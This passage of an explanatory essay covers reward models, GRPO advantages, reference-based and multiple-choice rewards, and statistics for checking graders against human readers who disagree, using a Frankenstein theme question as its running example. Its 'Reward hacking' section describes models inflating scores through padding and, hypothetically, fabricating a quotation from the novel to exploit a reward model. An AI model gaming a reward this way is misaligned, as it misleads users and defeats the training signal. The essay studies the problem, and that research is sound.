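A developer could defend the 98/2 result. If the model always gives A, 60% of readers get the answer they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Nobody gets a wrong answer, because the novel supports A. The harm appears only across many conversations, when nearly everyone who asks about *Frankenstein* reads about ambition and hardly anyone learns that critics defend other readings. Whether that harm outweighs giving an extra 8% of readers the answer they prefer depends on what the developer wants the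 model to do.

### When training ignores the size of the gap

Many developers now use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, explain how it works. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

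A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the group contains two copies of A and two of B, and the reward gap is the ideal 0.405. The average is halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so each copy of A gets an advantage of +1 and each copy of B gets −1. If 99% of readers had preferred A, the ideal gap would be 4.6, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1, so the algorithm treats a narrow preference the same as a near-unanimous one.

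A bad answer in the group changes this. If A, B and C have rewards of 0.405, 0 and −5, their advantages are 0.79, 0.62 and −1.41. Training then makes both supported readings, A and B, more likely and the piracy reading, C, less likely. Once the model stops writing about piracy, however, the algorithm starts to make B less likely too. A developer could stop training at that point, or give equal rewards to answers whose scores are close.

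### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it raises its score without giving better answers. The formula for divided opinion also shows why small errors in a reward model matter. If the reward model overrates padded answers by 0.2, training with β at 0.1 multiplies their odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.

Training also tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates most. If a reward model scores 1,000 equally good answers about ambition, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.6 on average. An algorithm that favours high scores therefore partly selects for errors. A larger β limits the damage by keeping the model being trained closer to where it started, but it also limits any real improvement.

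Reward models can rely too much on superficial features, and length is a common example. Li and colleagues trained small models with a reward model called GRM-LLaMA-3B, and human evaluators found that the trained models' answers tended to be long and wordy. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give reward hacking through superficial features as one reason for looking for another training signal.

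For the theme question, quotations could have the same effect. If readers tend to prefer essays that quote the novel, a reward model may learn to reward any text in quotation marks. The language model could then get a high score by inventing a speech in which Victor regrets his ambition. A program that searches the novel for each quotation would catch this, but it would still accept a real quotation that is unrelated to the claim it is meant to support.

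### Disputed answers in *Artificial Hivemind*

Real reward models may not record divided opinion as well as an ideal one would. *Artificial Hivemind* has unusually many judgements of each answer, which makes it possible to check. Jiang and colleagues took 50 of the open-ended queries they had collected. For each, they gathered 25 ratings of each of 15 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 judgements on each of 10 pairs of answers. This came to 31,250 judgements by 2,296 people.

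The researchers then compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from six reward models and four model judges (two models, each with two sets of criteria). They looked separately at answers of similar quality and at answers that people disagreed about, and tried several ways of selecting each group. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Answers included | Reward models | Model judges |
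|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 40% closest in quality, chosen within each query | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The 40% closest in quality, chosen across all queries | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 60 most disputed, by how widely the ratings were spread | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 60 most disputed, by the share of people outside the largest group | 0.322 | 0.281 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges agree less well with people on answers that are similar in quality and on disputed answers. Their figures mostly support this, but we should expect part of the drop however good the scorer is. Bathroom scales accurate to a kilogram will rank a random group of adults well, but will do badly on a group who all weigh about 70 kg. Disputed answers can cause the same problem because an answer with ratings spread from 1 to 5 usually has an average near the middle, so disputed answers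 tend to have similar averages.

How far the correlation falls also depends on how the researchers chose the answers. Comparisons between answers to the same query are the most relevant to the theme question, and in these the correlation for reward models fell only from 0.330 to 0.300. The fall was larger on pairs. The best reward model, from the Tülu 3 project, had a correlation of 0.404 on all 500 pairs and 0.205 on the 300 that people considered most alike. For GPT-4o with a general quality criterion, the correlation fell from 0.239 to 0.179.

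The low correlations on the full set, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.462 for individual reward models, are at least as worrying. The researchers also tested 56 language models by measuring how well each one predicted the text of an answer. This measure had an average correlation of 0.361 with the human ratings, higher than the average for reward models, even though it isn't designed to judge quality. Newer reward models may do better.

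Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give very different scores to answers that people rate about equally, and that models trained on those scores then overvalue one of the answers. The 60/40 calculation supports the second claim, but the correlations cannot confirm the first, because doubling every gap between scores would not change the correlations.

A more direct test would compare each reward gap with the votes. If 15 of 25 people prefer A to B, the gap should be near 0.405, whereas a gap of 2 corresponds to 88% of people preferring A. With only 25 votes, the human percentage could easily be 10 points off, so a developer must average over many pairs. The test also works only for a reward model whose scores are on the scale of the loss formula. The queries in the study include requests for mottos and advertisements, so a developer interested in literary questions would need to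 collect new votes.

### Preferences when neither text has errors

Reward models score as high as 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether reward models can still predict which of two texts people prefer when neither has an obvious fault. They had 20 language models write five responses to each writing task, and removed about 15% of the responses for problems such as bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

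WritingPreferenceBench is a test with 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. A scorer gets a pair right if it chooses the response the annotators preferred, so guessing would get 50%.

Four of the reward models return only a number. The other three are generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The first four averaged 52.7%, and fourteen model judges averaged 53.9%.

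| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | number only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | number only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | number only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | number only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

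Ying and colleagues report that generative reward models achieve 81.8%, but that is the best model's score in English. The three generative models average about 65% over both languages. The results for the models that return only a number also seem to contain an error, because AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same average. Without those two English results, the average for this type would be 54.7% instead of 52.7%.

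RM-Mistral did better than chance in English, although the researchers describe it and the other models that return only a number as statistically indistinguishable from chance. It scored 62.6%, whereas guessing on 1,200 pairs would give a score within about 3 points of 50% in 95% of cases. RM-Mistral's score is as good as that of the larger DeepSeek-based generative model. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor result on creative writing is not surprising.

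The evidence is weak for Ying and colleagues' suggestion that models need to reason explicitly to judge subjective quality. Two generative models of the same size are 25 points apart in English, so something other than writing out reasons must account for much of the difference. Reasoning didn't clearly help the model judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7%.

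The paper also emphasises how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8% in some comparisons. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where most scores are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs. With so few, a model that guessed would often score 15 points above or below 50%.

The rules for keeping pairs limit what the test can show about the theme question. If two annotators score A one point above B and the third scores B one point above A, the average scores differ by only a third of a point. The researchers would have dropped that pair if they used averages, so close splits like the 60/40 one are probably rare in the test. The test measures whether a reward model can predict a preference that most readers share, and most of the models did poorly even at that.

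A reward model that detects errors but can't rank two good answers can still skew how a trained model answers an interpretive question. It would reject piracy but could not reliably rank ambition against care. It still has to score both A and B, and the scores will rarely be equal. With β at 0.1, an accidental gap of 0.4 would lead the trained model to write one reading about 55 times as often as the other.

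### Rewards based on reference answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, a training signal computed by checking an answer against a fixed standard, such as a number or a unit test. Several research groups have looked for a similar signal for open-ended questions, and one approach is to return to reference answers.

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small model that compares an answer with a reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a rating from 1 to 5. Some examples came from MOCHA, a collection of human-scored answers to reading questions. They rescaled each rating s to (s − 1) ÷ 4, so a 4 becomes 0.75, and trained PrefBERT to reduce the squared difference between its score and the rescaled rating. PrefBERT reads the reference and the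 answer but not the question or the source text.

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with four different rewards on instructions and questions that call for long answers. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 3.59 | 53.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 40.7% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 47.9% |
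| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 70.7% |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B, a reward model | 3.99 | 71.6% |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward than before it. Training with PrefBERT worked about as well as training with a reward model 20 times its size. The scores may understate how well PrefBERT compares with the larger model, because model judges often favour long answers and training with the larger model encouraged them. Human raters also preferred models trained with PrefBERT to those trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore.

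On the theme question, PrefBERT would probably give A a high reward because it paraphrases the reference answer. It would probably give B a low reward because it can't check B against the novel, which supports it. The language model would then learn to write about ambition sooner than if it were trained on readers' votes, 40% of which favour B.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* proposes a method called RLVRR that breaks the reference into parts a program can check. A language model first lists the key points that an answer should cover. For each point, it picks keywords from the reference, and the program compares the order in which they appear in the two texts:

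content reward = average over key points of [longest shared keyword sequence ÷ length of the longer keyword sequence].

The language model also writes short programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. If there are several references, the program uses the best match for each key point.

Suppose the reference about ambition has one key point with two keywords, "danger" and "ambition". Candidate A contains only "ambition" and candidate C contains only "danger", so both get a content reward of 1/2, while B and D get 0. The method therefore has the same weakness as the overlap metrics. The researchers use three references, but this would help B and D only if the references give different readings. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in their training data. If one model wrote all three references for *Frankenstein*,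 they might well all be about ambition.

The base version of Qwen2.5-3B scored an average of 2.3 points higher on five benchmarks of instruction following and open-ended answers when trained with RLVRR than when trained with a reward model. For the version already trained to follow instructions, the difference was 2.7 points. The benchmarks are scored automatically, one of them by GPT-4.1-mini. IFEval and FollowBench, which measure whether a model follows instructions, account for about 73% of the gain with the base version and 65% with the other. A reward that checks length and formatting could plausibly raise scores on those two without making the model any better at interpreting a novel.

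### Rewards based on choosing between answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, VMR-RLVR, turns preference data into multiple-choice questions. The model sees a question and two answers in random order, reasons about them and picks the better one. A program gives it 1 if it picks the answer the dataset marks as preferred and 0 if it picks the other.

The program can verify which option the model chose, but not whether that option is better. If the dataset marks A as preferred to B, the model gets no reward for choosing B, however well it argues for it. If the dataset instead contains every reader's vote, the average reward is 0.6 for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B, so the best strategy is still to choose A every time. Zhang and colleagues use no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward discourages always choosing A. The effect on the model's own answers to the question is less clear, because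 these examples reward it only for choosing.

The method still uses a reward model. When the researchers trained only on multiple-choice questions, the model's answers became very short, so they added a small amount of ordinary training, in which a reward model scored written answers to 5% of the prompts in a dataset, with a weight of 0.1.

The main result is an average gain of 3.29 points over a reward model on seven benchmarks, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. But the two versions were trained on different sets of prompts. When both used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points. The gain was 2.30 points with a smaller reasoning model and different prompts, and only 0.50 points with a model that does not reason before answering.

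Model judges did much of the scoring. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers, rose by 10.6 points and accounts for nearly half of the 3.29-point average gain. Zhang and colleagues checked that the answers were about as long as those from ordinary reward-model training, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the whole gain. More preference data doesn't explain it either, since a standard method that trains directly on the same preference pairs averaged 33.77, compared with 40.76 for VMR-RLVR.

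In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes six answers to each request, and a generative reward model compares each answer with another of the six. The reward model first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks a winner. An answer gets +2 if it wins and −2 if it loses. Separate penalties discourage unnecessary plans and answers that are too long or too short.

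Writing new criteria for each request could suit interpretive questions. For a question about the theme of *Frankenstein*, the criteria might require a general claim supported by evidence. A and B could both meet those criteria, but the reward model still has to pick one. If it always rates A slightly higher, A gets +2 and B gets −2, the same rewards as if A had beaten C. Allowing a tie, with 0 for both answers, would avoid this.

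The reward model agreed with the preferred choice in 80.7% of pairs from LitBench, a collection of preferences about stories. According to Wei and colleagues, those preferences were judgements by commercial language models, not people. Their largest language model also improved from 77.11 to 82.42 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks, but a model trained as a critic gave those scores. Neither result shows how much human readers would prefer the trained model's writing.

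With any reward, a model's average quality score can rise while its range of interpretations shrinks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* reports that RLVRR preserves the diversity of a model's output, but differently worded answers could still share a single interpretation. A developer can check by asking the model for the theme of *Frankenstein* 100 times before training and 100 times afterwards, then having people group the answers by interpretation. If 50 answers are about ambition and 30 about care before training, and 97 are about ambition afterwards, the model has lost most of its range, even if every answer is well written and well supported.

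## Checking a grader when human readers disagree

A developer who wants to know whether training has narrowed a model's range of interpretations needs people who can group its answers consistently. Every other grader described so far also needs to be checked against people. For example, before using a model judge to decide whether *Frankenstein* supports an answer, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with those of readers who know the novel. These readers will disagree with one another, so no grader can match them all, and the evaluator has to decide how much agreement to expect and with whom.

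### How to run the test

The evaluator takes a sample of the answers that the grader will score, including some bad ones. Several people independently judge every answer in the sample, following the same instructions as the grader. The evaluator then chooses a statistic and calculates it for each pair of people and for the grader paired with each person.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared how well language models and people agreed on yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers labelled the same texts. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because any understanding they reached would have been missing from the models' instructions. All the models except an older, weaker one agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers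 agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less.

A grader can match human readers on one criterion and not on another. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) tests a grader of meeting summaries against two annotators, who labelled every item independently and gave a one-line reason for each label. On completeness, the grader agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but on conciseness and faithfulness it fell short of that level. A single overall figure could have hidden this difference.

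### Kappa, weighted kappa and tau

The simplest statistic is the percentage of answers on which two graders agree, but they can agree often by chance if both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both gave random verdicts but accepted answers as often as they do now. Suppose a reader and a model judge give these verdicts on 100 answers.

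| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Reader rejects | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 answers. Each accepts 80% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had accepted half the answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.6.

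Kappa can therefore be lower even when percentage agreement is higher. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge short answers by five models. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model, 0.618 against 0.656. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who rejected most of them would often have agreed by chance.

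Kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and allows for missing judgements. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

When graders use a scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance).

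Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a one-level difference has a penalty of 1 and a four-level difference has a penalty of 16. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge exactly matched the combined human label only 66.7% of the time on a five-level scale, but the kappa was 0.84 because most of the misses were small. Small misses still matter if the evaluator turns the scale into pass or fail, because a one-level difference can then change the result.

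Kendall's tau compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Six systems make 15 pairs. If a judge and a group of readers put 11 pairs in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. A random ranking of six systems would reach at least that value about 14% of the time. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties.

### When 60% of readers accept every answer

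Suppose that 60% of all readers would accept each answer in the sample. A grader that accepts every answer without reading it would agree with the majority verdict 100% of the time, but with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. No other rule would agree with a randomly chosen reader more often. Always rejecting would match 40% of the time, and accepting at random 60% of the time would match 52% of the time.

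Two randomly chosen readers agree only 52% of the time, so the grader also agrees with readers more often than they agree among themselves. When opinion is divided, the highest possible agreement between a grader and a single reader is the average size of the majority, which here is 60%. Researchers often mistakenly use agreement between people as the ceiling instead.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and pairs of them agreed 56.0% of the time. A model judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Matching a majority is usually easier than matching an individual, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, although the paper presents the judge's as well above the human one. A fairer test in the same paper removes one person at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as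 the person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

The choice of comparison also matters in the German clinical study. Kappa averaged 0.612 between pairs of physicians, but 0.709 between one physician and the consensus of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of all ten. It would have appeared to beat the physicians if Philipp and colleagues had used the first human figure, but it falls slightly short of the second, which is the right comparison.

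Kappa does detect a grader that accepts everything, because its kappa with any reader is 0. But two readers who each accept 60% of the answers independently also have an expected kappa of 0. This sample therefore can't show that a grader is good, so the evaluator has to add answers like C, the one about piracy. Suppose only 5% of readers accept C, perhaps by mistake, and answers like it make up half the sample. A grader that accepts the disputed answers and rejects those like C then matches a random reader 77.5% of the time, while one that accepts everything matches 32.5% of the time.

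If an evaluator uses only a few readers, their majority view may differ from that of all readers. If 60% of all readers would accept an answer, a majority of three randomly chosen readers will reject it about 35% of the time. With 25 readers, this still happens about 15% of the time.

### Three targets for a grader

The evaluator could ask the grader to match the majority verdict, the full distribution of verdicts, or the set of verdicts each reader finds reasonable.

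Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued against relying on the majority alone. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term fits A and B, which can both hold, but excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank sorts the usual treatments into those that resolve variation, by taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items, and those that keep it. Plank notes that most papers with methods for learning from varied labels still tested those methods against a single correct label.

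A grader that aims at the distribution returns a probability for each verdict. The evaluator can score it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one answer is

sum over verdicts of p × log(p ÷ q),

where p is the share of readers who gave a verdict and q is the grader's probability for it. If 60% of readers accept B, a grader that puts the probability of "accept" at 55% has a divergence of 0.005, and one that puts it at 90% has a divergence of 0.31. A grader that is certain of "accept" matches the majority perfectly, but its divergence is infinite because it gives no chance to a verdict that 40% of readers chose.

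The distribution still doesn't show when one person finds several ratings reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out this problem with the usual method, forced choice, which allows each person only one rating. They propose a response set instead, in which each person marks every rating that could reasonably apply. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 readers judging B.

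| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "accept" reasonable | 60 | 45 |
| Find only "reject" reasonable | 40 | 25 |
| Find both reasonable | 0 | 30 |
| Accept when forced to choose | 60 | 60 |
| Include "accept" in the response set | 60 | 75 |
| Include "reject" in the response set | 40 | 55 |

Half of the 30 undecided readers in group 2 accept B when they have to choose. Both groups then split 60/40 with the same majority, although readers in group 1 are firmly divided and many in group 2 could go either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions tell people what to do when several ratings seem right.

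Scoring a judge by how often its forced choices match those of human readers can make a good judge look bad. Suppose the judge and the readers agree on which answers could reasonably be either accepted or rejected. When forced to choose, the judge always rejects these answers, while readers usually accept them. Its choices then often differ from theirs, even though it interprets the answers as they do. Another judge could match the readers' choices more often without identifying which answers are open to dispute.

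Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. The standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked as the best judge of toxicity with response sets and the second worst with forced choices.

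The models gave both kinds of rating, but the existing human data contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one rating would also have found the other reasonable, and they tried a range of assumptions. The loss can be as large as 31%, but that figure isn't an estimate of the usual loss. Regardless of the usual loss, they recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions where possible, and otherwise collecting response sets. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset and use it to estimate the rest. In their experiments, a subset of about 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.

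For the theme question, response sets are the best of the three targets. A critic who prefers the reading about ambition can still mark "accept" for B, but a forced choice might record only the preference. The distribution of forced choices therefore partly measures popularity, and a majority vote would reject any sound reading that most readers dislike. With response sets, the evaluator still has to decide how many readers must include "accept" for a reading to count as supported. If the threshold is at least 70%, B passes in group 2 and fails in group 1.

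### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or ignorance, and a grader should not have to reproduce it. To identify it, the evaluator needs readers' reasons as well as their verdicts. Two readers might both reject B, one because "Victor raises the creature with care", which gets the plot wrong, and the other because the dying Victor puts his own species first, which is a reasonable argument.

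*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure based on this idea. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still approved of their own explanation.

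In one item, annotators read that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it does and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four annotators later rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it. Another called the statements contradictory because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. That annotator later withdrew the explanation, but two of the others accepted it, so even this procedure doesn't always give a clear result.

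| Labels counted | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still approved of them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators approved of | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Part of the rise in agreement is automatic, because removing labels that other people reject leaves fewer differences. The last column is more informative because it shows that many items still had more than one label after the annotators had reconsidered, so the original variation included both mistakes and real differences. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the proportions would be different in an ordinary sample.

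An evaluator can also check whether different graders have trouble with the same answers. Nakamura and colleagues found that the language models disagreed most on texts that also divided the human coders. They attribute this pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, since careless slips by one person would not produce it. When they clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the coders and between the coders and the models. By contrast, Han and Kim's rewritten rubrics did not increase their judges' agreement with people.

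Shared disagreement doesn't prove that several labels are right, because the text may also be hard to understand. Models can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a question has only one correct answer.

Before readers judge anything, the evaluator can ask them a few factual questions, such as whether Victor brings up the creature, to identify those who don't know the story. It is safer to exclude readers for getting these questions wrong than for giving unusual verdicts.

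### What experts disagree about

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined these problems for long answers to computer science research questions. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, had five experts compare reports by six AI systems. For each question, two experts read the same three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took each expert 45 to 50 minutes per question. The researchers turned the medals for 200 questions into 600 comparisons of two reports.

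The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the comparisons. The model judge, which averaged its scores for four criteria, agreed with an expert 51.6% of the time. Both figures count it as disagreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that the experts' figure rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit, but this can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45.0% would bring the total to only 77.5%.

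The judge's rankings matched the experts' more closely for whole systems than for single reports. Tau-b was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports, or 0.60 and 0.36 on the comparisons where the experts agreed with each other. Much of the disagreement about systems involved Elicit, which the judge placed second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The researchers had put all the reports into one format and suspect that this made Elicit's less appealing to people. That may be true, but leaving out the system that the judge misplaced is bound to raise the correlation, and a perfect ranking of five systems depends on only ten pairs.

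An overall preference also gave little information about the judge's separate criteria. In two smaller experiments, the experts rated each criterion as well as awarding medals. They chose benchmark questions in or near their own field for one experiment and wrote questions about topics they had researched for the other. The table shows how often the judge's score for each criterion agreed with the experts' medals and with their ratings of that criterion.

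| Judge's criterion | Chosen questions: medals | Chosen questions: same criterion | Own questions: medals | Own questions: same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Claims that have full support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
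| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

For coverage, agreement more than doubled when the experts rated coverage itself, so the low figure for medals came mostly from asking a different question. This is another reason to ask readers whether *Frankenstein* supports an answer, as well as which essay is better.

Experts agreed with the judge less on questions they had written themselves, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist, but the evidence is thin. The experiments had only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the gap between 65.0% and 57.3% agreement could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also used different questions, a fifth expert and a replacement for Elicit.

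In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and saw the judge's reasons where available. They could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often on questions they had merely chosen, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions. Someone who knows *Frankenstein* only moderately well might give in to a confident judge where a specialist would see two defensible views. The evaluator should collect readers' verdicts before showing them the judge's.

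### Good rankings from unreliable scores

*CUS-QA* also found that automatic graders agreed with humans more closely on systems than on single answers, although its questions are factual. On text questions, a judge based on LLaMA 3.3 70B had an average correlation with humans of 0.95 when ranking systems and 0.79 when judging single answers. For chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. The paper uses different kinds of correlation at the two levels, so the size of each drop is only approximate. The gap was similar on LALA's literary and linguistic questions.

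A judge's random errors largely cancel out when its scores are averaged over hundreds of questions, as differences between examiners do over a long exam. They do not cancel out for a person who receives one wrong mark, or for a model that receives one wrong reward in training. A bias against one reading remains in both individual scores and the average.

*CUS-QA* counted an answer as correct only if both annotators accepted it. That works when annotators rarely disagree, and these agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.84 for correctness and 0.70 for relevance. But the rule would be harsh for interpretive questions. If 60% of readers accept B, two randomly chosen readers will both accept it only 36% of the time.

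### Bias and abstention

A judge with good average agreement can still favour certain models. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts on the same answers from judges in other model families. Four of the five models that graded themselves accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the outside judges did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often than the outside judges did.

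Every judge saw the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. General leniency could explain part of it, since a judge that accepts more answers from every model would also accept more of its own. The evaluator could subtract the judge's leniency towards other models' answers, or compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with the physicians' verdicts on them.

The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never did. A judge that always gives a verdict doesn't flag answers that a person should check. For an obscure novel, the evaluator could instead run several judges and send the answers they disagree on to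 human readers, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend for political texts.

### What to report

An evaluator should report how many people judged each answer, what they knew about the subject, and whether they worked independently. Even trained markers may not agree closely, as Ofqual's figures for English exams show. The evaluator should also report the spread of verdicts, because an answer that 60% of readers accept and one that 95% accept have the same majority label. Plank asks researchers to release every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data, so others can try a different target or threshold.

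Readers of the results also need to know which answers the evaluator removed. Philipp and colleagues excluded 374 of 19,000 answers, or 2.0%, because the physicians reached no consensus. WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs with a clear preference. Such filtering can make a grader look better than it is. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 51.6% to 62.4% when they counted only the comparisons on which the experts agreed. Evaluators should ideally report agreement both before and after filtering.

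The choice of systems can matter even more. When Hwang and colleagues compared only two systems of very different quality, the judge agreed with the experts 83.7% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the two best systems. Evaluators who want to use a judge to compare systems of similar quality should therefore test it on such systems.

Each agreement figure also needs a margin of uncertainty. Philipp and colleagues estimated theirs with a bootstrap. They drew 200 questions at random from their core set of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated the statistic. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which for the best judge's kappa ran from 0.619 to 0.754. They kept all five answers to a question together because answers to the same question are likely to be similarly easy or hard.

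The interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but it treats the ten physicians as fixed. On the theme question, replacing a few critics of one school with critics of another could change the result more than replacing some of the answers. The evaluator should therefore resample the readers too, and recruit enough from each school to estimate how much their judgments vary.
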